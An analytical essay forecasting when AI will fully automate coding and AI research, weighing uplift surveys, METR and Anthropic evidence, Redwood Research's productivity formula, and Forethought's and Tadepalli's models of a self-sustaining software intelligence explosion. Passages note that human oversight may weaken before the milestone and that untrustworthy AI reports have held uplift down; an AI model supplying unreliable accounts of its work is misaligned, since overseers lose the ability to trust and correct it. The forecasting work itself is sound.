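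The preferred replacement was coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The AI Futures Project assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. If *U* is today's uplift, *U*\* is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and *d* is the doubling time of the gain, then:

time remaining = *d* × log₂((*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the finishing line at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The gain, which is uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which leads from August 2026 to May 2028. The full model's median finishing line is 32 rather than 20, but the next table, which uses a five-month doubling time throughout, shows that this matters little compared with the starting point.

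| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Source of the figure | Months to 20x | Months to 32x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of a METR study | 44 | 48 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 | 25 |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 | 17 |

Changing the definition of replacing human programmers makes the forecast date about four months later, while the disagreement over how much AI helps programmers today shifts it by two and a half years. METR thought its low figure was biased downwards, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

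The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later, which would mean the gain above 1x doubled every two months. But the first figure was a median among heavy users of Claude Code, and the second was a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time of five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

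A third method extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this encouraging, though the forecasters had chosen the settings for all three and admitted that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. As a separate check, they compared real events with AI 2027 and found that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

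Three months later, the forecasts moved much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had given only even odds of one arriving before 2029.

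The forecasters reached the new date using several methods. A straight-line projection of recent gains in research taste gives the second half of 2027, and an exponential projection of the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028. The AI Futures Model gives February 2027 if the forecasters keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. That last result deserves the least weight, because the model gave the observed speed-up such a low probability that its structure may be wrong, and keeping only the few matching simulations doesn't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch but reached no strong conclusion.

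The METR estimate has other possible explanations. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2024) notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. Tadepalli (2026) suspects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that more chips for experiments caused much of the speedup. Tadepalli also objects that evidence about AI research doesn't show whether AI would go on to beat experts in every other field, where data may be harder to collect.

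### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of its merged code, based on company records of the lines that reach its production codebase. The count is cautious, because the records miss some of Claude's work and software, not people, generates some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. But counting lines doesn't measure how well Claude would do without the engineers who set its goals and review its work. The eightfold rise in code merged per engineer has the same weakness, and it also doesn't measure quality. Many employees, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and is now about as good.

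Success without correction is closer to what the Automated Coder requires. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. However, another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded, and the mix of tasks changes as employees learn what to hand over. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in two hours by working through the possible settings one at a time, which would have taken an engineer two or three days.

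OpenAI's results are more uneven. The company's willingness to dismiss its programmers would depend on the important work its agents do worst, not on work they already do well, such as monitoring training runs. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks in inference, which means running a finished model for its users. A company that dismissed its programmers at that success rate would struggle to deliver its product.

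Performance on longer tasks is a similar reason for caution. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were finishing only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Both can be true because an intern has a supervisor, but an Automated Coder would have to work without one. Naam found that AI 2027 projected task lengths at 80% success that were more than a hundred times what OpenAI and Google observed in their own work.

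AI does best when someone else has set the goal. In Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, for example, the average speed-up rose from about 3x to about 52x in a year. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing models with each other and with a skilled person is more informative, because they all face the same task.

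METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested people working with AI on a similar task. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold improvement. Every participant had AI, so people who expected it to help had less reason to stay away than in METR's earlier study. The result also didn't depend on participants' estimates of their own productivity. But the pilot had no group working without AI, and it used the kind of task on which models have improved fastest.

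Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions, held from January to March 2026, in which researchers were investigating an open-ended problem with Claude and had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

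The sample favours the models because it includes only moments when the researcher had just made a poor choice. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been a strong one, partly to check whether the judge was biased towards Claude, and the models' suggestions won about 20% of the time. If every moment in research belonged to one of these two groups, a model that won 64% of the time in the first and 20% in the second would beat the researcher more than half the time only if at least 68% of moments were poor ones. The real proportion is unknown. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore good evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but weak evidence that it has reached the human level.

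The AI Futures Project cites preliminary tests by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste. Those tests used tasks with verifiable answers, whereas much of a research director's work involves questions that take months to answer.

### What a fourfold uplift implies

The most disputed figure comes from Anthropic's research staff, who reported getting four times as much done with Mythos Preview on projects they would have worked on anyway. It is unclear how much faster AI progresses if they really do.

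Anthropic thought the effect was modest. The model's system card, which reports its safety tests, estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the one Anthropic observed, or about 40x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calculates instead that an uplift of about 5x would double the pace, and that a true fourfold uplift would make progress 1.75 times as fast.

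Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, starts by asking what would happen if everyone at the company worked *X* times faster, with no change in the supply of chips for experiments. Research would speed up by less than *X*, because the chips would hold it back. Redwood Research guesses that it would speed up by *X* to the power 0.55. Better research methods account for about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the other third, which faster staff don't affect. So:

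speed of progress = ⅔ × *X*^0.55 + ⅓

At *X* = 4, the first part is two thirds of 2.14, and the total is about 1.76. The exponent is a guess, and Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. The following table shows how much the result depends on the exponent.

| Exponent on labour | Speed of progress at 4x uplift | Uplift that doubles progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 39x |
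| 0.3 | 1.34 | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.76 | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.09 | 3.7x |

Anthropic's answer requires an exponent of about 0.25, just outside Redwood Research's range. That would mean chips limit research much more than staff do. The AI Futures Model falls between the two, with about 8x needed to double progress.

They may also mean different things by uplift. Redwood Research's *X* covers everything an employee does, including meetings and thinking. An employee who says last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI is making a weaker claim, because without AI they would have chosen different work. Some of the extra output may be low-value work that nobody would have done by hand. Redwood Research guessed that the true speed-up was only about 1.55x, and that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x. By its formula, a 1.55x speed-up would make progress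 18% faster.

This could reconcile the two estimates. If the survey exaggerates the gain by a constant factor, so that a reported gain of 3 (an uplift of 4x) corresponds to a real gain of 0.55, then a reported uplift of 40x corresponds to a real one of about 8x, the level at which progress doubles in the AI Futures Model. Anthropic's sentence would then be roughly right if it meant uplift as reported in the survey, but badly wrong if it meant real productivity. Redwood Research asked Anthropic which it meant, because Redwood would have cut its median time to an Automated Coder from four years to 1.3 if it had believed the 4x literally.

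By the same formula, the 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI in the November estimates requires a real uplift of about 3.7x, close to what Anthropic's staff had claimed in March and far above Redwood Research's guess at the time. But the formula holds chips constant. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company with faster researchers would buy more chips for them to use. Doubling the rate of progress takes an uplift of 5.3x with a fixed supply of research chips, but only 3x if the company also doubles that supply. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once growth in research chips is counted.

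### Does progress change at the milestone?

Redwood Research's formula can also estimate the Automated Coder's own contribution to progress. The estimate assumes that coding takes up a fixed share of researchers' work, that AI speeds up only the coding, and that the supply of chips stays the same. Amdahl's law then gives the uplift for the whole job, and the formula converts this into the speed of progress.

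| Coding uplift | Progress if coding is 50% of the work | Progress if coding is 80% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2x | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 5x | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| 10x | 1.26 | 1.68 |
| 20x (Automated Coder) | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| 100x | 1.30 | 1.91 |

Neither column changes abruptly at 20x. Most of the benefit comes while programmers are still indispensable, and the curve is already flattening by the time the company could do without them. If coding is half the work, going from a tenfold uplift to the Automated Coder makes progress about 2% faster. The table may understate the importance of coding, because researchers would choose experiments that need more programming if programming were easier. That would make the curve steeper but would not create an abrupt change at 20x.

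The November forecast is consistent with this. If AI has already made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, much of the acceleration came while the company still needed its programmers. AI 2027 had the order roughly right, with better coding leading to faster research, but it tied the change too closely to one date.

A sharper change is possible if the last coding tasks all depend on the same missing ability. The AI Futures Project's model has a setting for this, which ranges from AI doing most coding tasks long before it can do them all to AI learning nearly all of them at about the same level of capability. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. The forecaster Brendan Halstead suggests that the final obstacle may be whether people can trust what the AI reports, since untrustworthy work has already held uplift down. If so, one advance in reliability could make a group of tasks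 safe to hand over at once. The company's coding output would then jump, though a shortage of chips and good ideas would still reduce the effect on progress.

AI could develop good research taste at nearly the same time as it automates coding. Kokotajlo guesses that by the time AI speeds up coding tenfold or a hundredfold, its taste will be improving substantially too, and in the model AI matches the taste of a median company researcher at about the tenfold speedup. Research would then accelerate steeply soon after the Automated Coder, mainly because of AI's better judgement about experiments. A company that automated coding while its AI's taste stayed poor would get only the modest gains in the table.

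The Automated Coder is therefore a marker on a fairly smooth path. It is more useful than a percentage of code because it depends on whether AI can do the whole job. A company could come close to testing this by giving the same months of real work to a group of programmers without AI and a set of agents without programmers. The result would show how near the company was to the milestone, but not whether progress was about to become self-sustaining. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly treats the evidence from Anthropic as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only a moderate one to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards.

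The milestone is also a poor guide to when human oversight weakens. Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code entirely and spend their time reviewing Claude's code once it is as good as theirs. Many of them think it already is, but the company still depends on them to choose goals and catch mistakes. Engineers can lose their detailed knowledge of a codebase years before anyone would choose to do without them.

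## Returns to software research above one

Even if a company automated all the work of its programmers and researchers, its progress would not necessarily keep speeding up. Better software would supply more AI research labour, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to software research (*r*), the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

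### Jones's growth model

The economist Charles Jones, who also made the argument about weak links, published a model in 1995 of how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. If *A* is software efficiency and *I* is the research effort going on at a given moment, then:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *I*^λ / *A*^β

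The constant θ only sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much a laboratory gains by putting more researchers to work at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When λ is below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0.5, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the growth from the same effort. The returns to research, *r*, are λ divided by β.

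The link to doublings is easiest to see when λ = 1, meaning no effort is wasted. Solving the equation then shows that *A*^β rises in proportion to cumulative research effort. Doubling the cumulative effort doubles *A*^β, so *A* itself doubles 1/β = *r* times. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, which is four times as much at *r* = 0.5, twice as much at *r* = 1, and about 1.4 times as much at *r* = 2.

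While people do the research, extra effort has to come from hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, the effort grows with the software. Chips that ran 1,000 AI researchers can run 2,000 after efficiency doubles. The next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times the effort and has twice the labour, so the time it takes changes by a factor of:

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* is below one, this factor is above one, so each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows. When *r* is above one, each doubling takes less time and progress accelerates. At exactly one, the extra labour from each doubling just covers the extra difficulty of the next, so the threshold is not an arbitrary choice. The total elasticity *E* has the same three regimes, since it equals 1 + λ − β here and so exceeds one exactly when *r* does.

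The dividing line is at one only if *A* measures the research labour that a given stock of chips supplies. If *A* instead measures training efficiency, and a laboratory uses each doubling of it to train a smarter model worth four times as much labour, the line is at 0.5. The behaviour would still change at the same point, but *r* would have a different value there, so comparing published values of *r* requires checking what the efficiency figure measures.

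### How slowly an acceleration can start

Forethought illustrates the regimes with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and in the equations efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

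Those two cases correspond to an *r* of about 0.6 and 1.7. Values closer to one give much less dramatic results. The next table assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, that no parallel effort is wasted, and that the first doubling takes eight months.

| *r* | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 13.5 | 197 |
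| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 50 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 26 |

At *r* = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 11% less time than the last. The laboratory reaches a sixteenfold gain only five months sooner than it would at *r* = 1. Its rate of progress takes about three years to double, compared with 14 months at *r* = 2.

Wasted effort slows the acceleration further. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a simulation study by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, assumes in its middle case that doubling the research labour makes progress only about 23% faster. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would then take 3.4% less time than the last, so the pace would double only after twenty doublings, a millionfold gain in efficiency.

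At first, a laboratory's starting speed can matter more than whether *r* is above one. Forethought's first report describes a laboratory with *r* at 0.7 whose first doubling of efficiency takes a month and whose next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Its progress is slowing, but its efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in the first year. The laboratory in the table with *r* at 1.2 is accelerating, but its efficiency only triples in that time. The first laboratory therefore leaves less time to respond, at least during that year.

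An *r* of exactly one would be a remarkable coincidence. Forethought suggests that governments might still keep progress close to a steady exponential by tightening restrictions when it sped up and relaxing them when it slowed, much as they did with Covid lockdowns.

### Measuring *r*

The same equation applies whoever does the research, so economists can estimate *r* from the years when people did nearly all of it. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth of research effort multiplied by λ must equal the growth of efficiency multiplied by β. Rearranging this gives:

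*r* = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Tadepalli pools four estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient at fixed tasks and finds a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. The staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth factor by the logarithm of the second gives 1.07.

This shortcut can give a very inaccurate estimate when growth is not steady. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the shortcut puts *r* at 2.4. Fitting the whole equation to the data, including a sudden gain in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, gives 0.83. The best-measured piece of software, Stockfish, therefore probably has an *r* below one, although the margin of error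 extends above one.

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and combined it with deliberately vague starting assumptions. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended the method to language models, measuring research effort by the number of published papers.

| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
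|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
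| Tadepalli | AI on fixed tasks | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Forethought, first report | AI software in general | None given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 on fixed chips |
| Forethought, simulation | Fully automated AI research | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

The ranges are statistical intervals, except for Forethought's, which rest partly on judgement. Most of the ranges include the value one. The range for language models, the most relevant case, is entirely above one, but Ho and Whitfill put little trust in it. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections between layers, which came to language models from computer vision.

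Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure of effort, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. Changing the measure lowers their estimate of *r* for language models from well above one to about 0.96. This measure has the opposite gap, because it ignores academic research. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would push *r* back up.

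Cause and effect are also hard to separate. If a field attracts researchers because it is already advancing quickly, a rise in both effort and efficiency is weak evidence of how much an extra researcher contributes. Erdil and colleagues could not solve this problem for chess. They also re-examined a well-known estimate that *r* is about 0.3 for the productivity of the American economy, and they could not rule out from the data that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

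Even a perfect estimate of the returns would come from ordinary conditions, like those in the economies Jones was describing, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. After full automation, it might grow a thousandfold almost at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that the model doesn't limit how much research can be done in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. In reality, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

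### From past data to automated research

For its simulation, Forethought started with the estimate for computer vision and adjusted it in five steps.

| Step | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, for training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after the main training run, for instance through fine-tuning | 4 |
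| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Easy gains run out before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The upward and downward corrections are both large and nearly cancel, so the result is sensitive to each. In the first correction, Forethought assumed that a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of research labour. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. If every other step is unchanged, the final value of *r* is almost exactly one using 1.7 and about 1.5 using 2.5.

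Two of the downward corrections address the objection that the number of chips also grew during the years covered by past estimates. More chips allowed more experiments, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added chips. Forethought reduces *r* by a quarter. Ho and Whitfill would divide *r* by three, which puts all of their estimates below one.

Larger machines also created new easy problems for researchers. An algorithm that works only at a large scale could not have been found, or would not have been worth finding, before machines of that size existed. To correct for this, Forethought compared two estimates of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every nine months in one estimate and every sixteen months in the other, which held the level of ability fixed.

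The true correction could be far larger. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that explains a nearly 7,000-fold gain in AI training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If only that factor counted, *r* would be about 0.1. This is too pessimistic for a company that already has enormous machines, since it could use algorithms that help only at a large scale. But past data cannot show how many such algorithms are left to find once the scale stops growing.

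Forethought estimates that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a probability of about 60% that it is above one when AI takes over the research. This is a reasonable summary of weak evidence, and it leaves a large chance that progress would slow even with fully automated research.

### How much progress might fit into a year

The simulation begins when AI can replace all of a company's researchers. Like AI 2027's superhuman coder, the AI replacements are 30 times as numerous and 30 times as fast as the humans. Forethought assumes that software progress would become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, because researchers working in parallel duplicate effort and share the same chips. In a survey, five AI researchers expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast. A simple formula gives a 15-fold speedup for software, the product of a 2.8-fold gain from more researchers and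 a 5.5-fold gain from faster ones.

The simulation assumes that the company's stock of chips then stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe. Forethought runs the simulation many times with different values for the initial speed-up, *r*, the amount of wasted effort and the distance to the limits of software. It assumes that software has recently supplied half of AI progress and chips the other half, so fitting three years of overall progress into one year through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress.

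The next table gives the results. Its last column shows what the same range of initial speed-ups would produce if the pace then stayed constant.

| Progress at the recent overall rate | Probability in the simulation | Probability at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years within one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 21% |
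| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the two columns are nearly the same because the runs that accelerate roughly offset those that fade or approach the limits. The headline result therefore depends mostly on the assumed initial speed-up. Over four months, however, acceleration from the loop doubles the chance of three years' progress and makes ten years' progress possible. So a forecast of a dramatic first year is weak evidence that *r* exceeds one, but a forecast of a very intense few months depends on *r* being above one.

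Three years is about the time between GPT-2, which could barely hold a conversation, and ChatGPT. In this scenario, the advance would start from systems that already matched human researchers.

Forethought also tested whether the time needed to train each new model would hold progress back. A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, it could use a thirtyfold gain to train a model in a third of the time with ten times as much effective computing power. Accounting for training time in this way barely changed the results. A version in which AI gradually takes over the research had a larger effect, raising the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%. That version starts earlier, when software has more room to improve and *r* is higher, with a median of 1.7.

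### How far software can improve

Returns above one cannot last forever. No algorithm will let a pocket calculator think like an expert, so efficiency has a limit at which further research achieves nothing and *r* is zero. Forethought's simulation lowers *r* by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency until it reaches that limit.

If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls to one after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit, counted in doublings. In the median case, software can improve by eleven orders of magnitude, or a hundred billion times. The acceleration would end after less than two orders of magnitude, when software had improved roughly seventyfold. Progress would then continue for a long time, but it would slow down. If *r* started at 2.4, the acceleration would last for more than six orders of magnitude.

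Forethought estimates the distance by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ computer operations. Forethought supposes that training the first AI able to do all AI research will take about 10²⁸, so matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. It allows for anything from 100-fold to 1,000,000-fold.

Forethought then adds the gains from ways software could learn better than a person. Human brains may get far too little experience for their size, and Forethought guesses that fixing this would bring a gain of between ten and 100,000 times. Only a small part of that experience concerns AI research, and better teaching material could make it more useful. The brain also has to work with slow signals and a learning method that evolution happened to find. Multiplying these guesses gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude.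 Forethought lowers the top figure to 10 in case it has counted some gains twice, which brings the total to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated system.

Even the bottom of that range is a millionfold gain, and Forethought concedes that such gains would be much bigger than any on record. It also cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that AI researchers could find an equally efficient method on a fixed stock of chips, or how *r* would change along the way. Returns might hold up until software neared its limit, or collapse early because the remaining improvements needed huge experiments.

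Every improvement that people and partly automated laboratories make uses up some of the easier gains, so Forethought thinks an explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon, while *r* is still high.

### The closing of the loop

These estimates make it hard to treat *r* = 1 as a breakpoint in the automation of research. *r* describes how hard the research problem is, whether people or AI systems work on it. In computer vision it may have been above one throughout the past decade, yet no explosion followed, because better vision software did not supply more researchers. If *r* is 1.4 and the research effort grows by 10% a year, efficiency grows at a steady rate of about 14% a year.

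As AI takes over research, the source of the research effort changes, but *r* does not rise through one. If *r* only declines, as in Forethought's simulation, its fall below one marks the end of an acceleration. The event to look for is therefore AI supplying enough of the labour for better software to drive further research. The value of *r* then determines whether progress accelerates.

How much labour is enough also depends on *r*. Once AI can do every research task, a laboratory with a fixed staff *L* and AI research labour *X* has a capacity of *L* + *X*, as in Tadepalli's model. A 1% improvement in software adds 1% to *X* but nothing to *L*, so the total rises by only *X*/(*L* + *X*) of a percent. Progress accelerates when:

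*r* × *X*/(*L* + *X*) > 1

| *r* | Share of research labour AI must supply | AI labour for each unit of human labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | No share is enough | None |
| 1.07 | 93% | 14 |
| 1.2 | 83% | 5 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 3.6 | 28% | 0.4 |

A laboratory with enough chips to run the equivalent of millions of researchers would pass any of these points almost as soon as AI could do all the work. If the first such AI were so expensive to run that it supplied only three times as much labour as the staff, *r* would have to be above 1.33 for progress to start accelerating immediately. If *r* were lower, progress would not start to accelerate until efficiency improved further or the laboratory bought more chips. AI that can do only some of the tasks must meet a further condition, because the tasks left to people can slow the rest of the work.

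The laboratory could estimate its AI labour reasonably well, but because *r* is uncertain, the crossing could come as early as when AI does about a quarter of the labour, or never. The laboratory's growth rate would be little help in identifying the crossing at the time. With fixed staff and chips, growth slows before the crossing as ideas get harder to find, and speeds up afterwards as AI labour takes over. The growth rate is therefore at its lowest and hardly changing at the crossing, so the start of a self-sustaining acceleration would look like a plateau.

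## Self-sustaining progress before full automation

If AI can do every research task, progress accelerates once AI supplies enough of the labour and the returns to research are above one. While people still do some of the tasks, their slower work can hold back the rest, but several models published in 2026 allow progress to sustain itself even then. If these models are right, a safeguard that takes effect at full automation could come too late.

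### Taking over tasks and getting cheaper to run

Tadepalli separates two ways AI improves. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and it rises when, for example, AI learns to design experiments. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power, so it rises when AI writes the same code with half the computing power. Capability approaches 100% but never reaches it, so people always have some tasks left to do.

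With chips and staff fixed, progress sustains itself only if two numbers are both above one:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

As in Jones's growth model, λ measures how much a laboratory gains from doing more research at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, appears because a smaller human share raises output more when other work can partly make up for tasks people leave undone.

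Efficiency returns are *r*, the returns to software research, where efficiency is measured by the cost of running AI. Human tasks place a ceiling on research, and capability returns are the number of times this ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

If AI gets much cheaper to run but learns few new tasks, the work left to people becomes the bottleneck and progress slows. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

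If AI instead learns nearly every task but costs as much to run as before, the laboratory only spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. A constant-size research workforce can't keep up as ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

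### Estimating the two returns

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns from the growth rates of efficiency and research staff given earlier, here in natural logarithms:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Half the weight in the 0.92 goes to an estimate that Tadepalli adopts from Hans Gundlach and colleagues. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell 3.2-fold a year, a rate of 1.17. Using this estimate alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36. The other three estimates concern training models rather than the cost of running them.

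Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The remaining question is how much research work consists of longer tasks. In the baseline case, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than larger training runs. This gives:

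(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The 1.31 measures how quickly the amount of work decreases as tasks get longer, and 0.61 is σ. The rounded inputs give a slightly higher figure than Tadepalli's 3.45.

The estimate of 3.45 depends on the 1.31 figure, which comes from only fifteen METR tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. Including tasks as short as one hour lowers that figure to 0.52, which would reduce capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead would have almost the same effect on capability returns. Either change alone would leave them above one, so the condition would still hold, but both together would reduce them to about 0.5.

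Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges that published evidence supports.

| Returns above one | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The finding that efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws is firmer. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The rest depends on how efficiency combines with those inputs. Both conditions hold in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

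At the baseline, the resulting acceleration would be very gradual. Once AI does nearly all the work, doubling cumulative research effort would raise the growth rate by about 5%. In the model, a regulator could also prevent this acceleration by reducing efficiency returns by about 6%, no matter how fast capability improved.

### When the acceleration would begin

Tadepalli's conditions describe the long run, so they don't show when the acceleration starts. The next table gives an example with the baseline returns and with chips and staff held fixed. It assumes that AI supplies twice as much labour as the staff when it can do half of the tasks, and that parallel research wastes no effort.

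| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour for each unit of human labour | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None in use | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.4 | 1.39 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 1.64 |
| 80% | 4.1 | 1.56 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 1.48 |
| 96% | 15 | 1.45 |
| 99% | 45 | 1.50 |
| 99.9% | 280 | 1.66 |

Progress speeds up at first because people can concentrate on fewer tasks. It then slows because AI has learned more tasks than it has the labour to do. Lasting acceleration begins when AI supplies about fourteen times as much labour as the human staff, the same figure as for a fully automated laboratory with returns of 1.07. At that point, about 4% of tasks still need people.

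The early rows are the least reliable, because Tadepalli used only long tasks to estimate how fast the human share shrinks. A laboratory with far more AI labour would also avoid the dip. But the example shows that self-sustaining acceleration can begin before full automation, and that an earlier speed-up doesn't prove it has begun.

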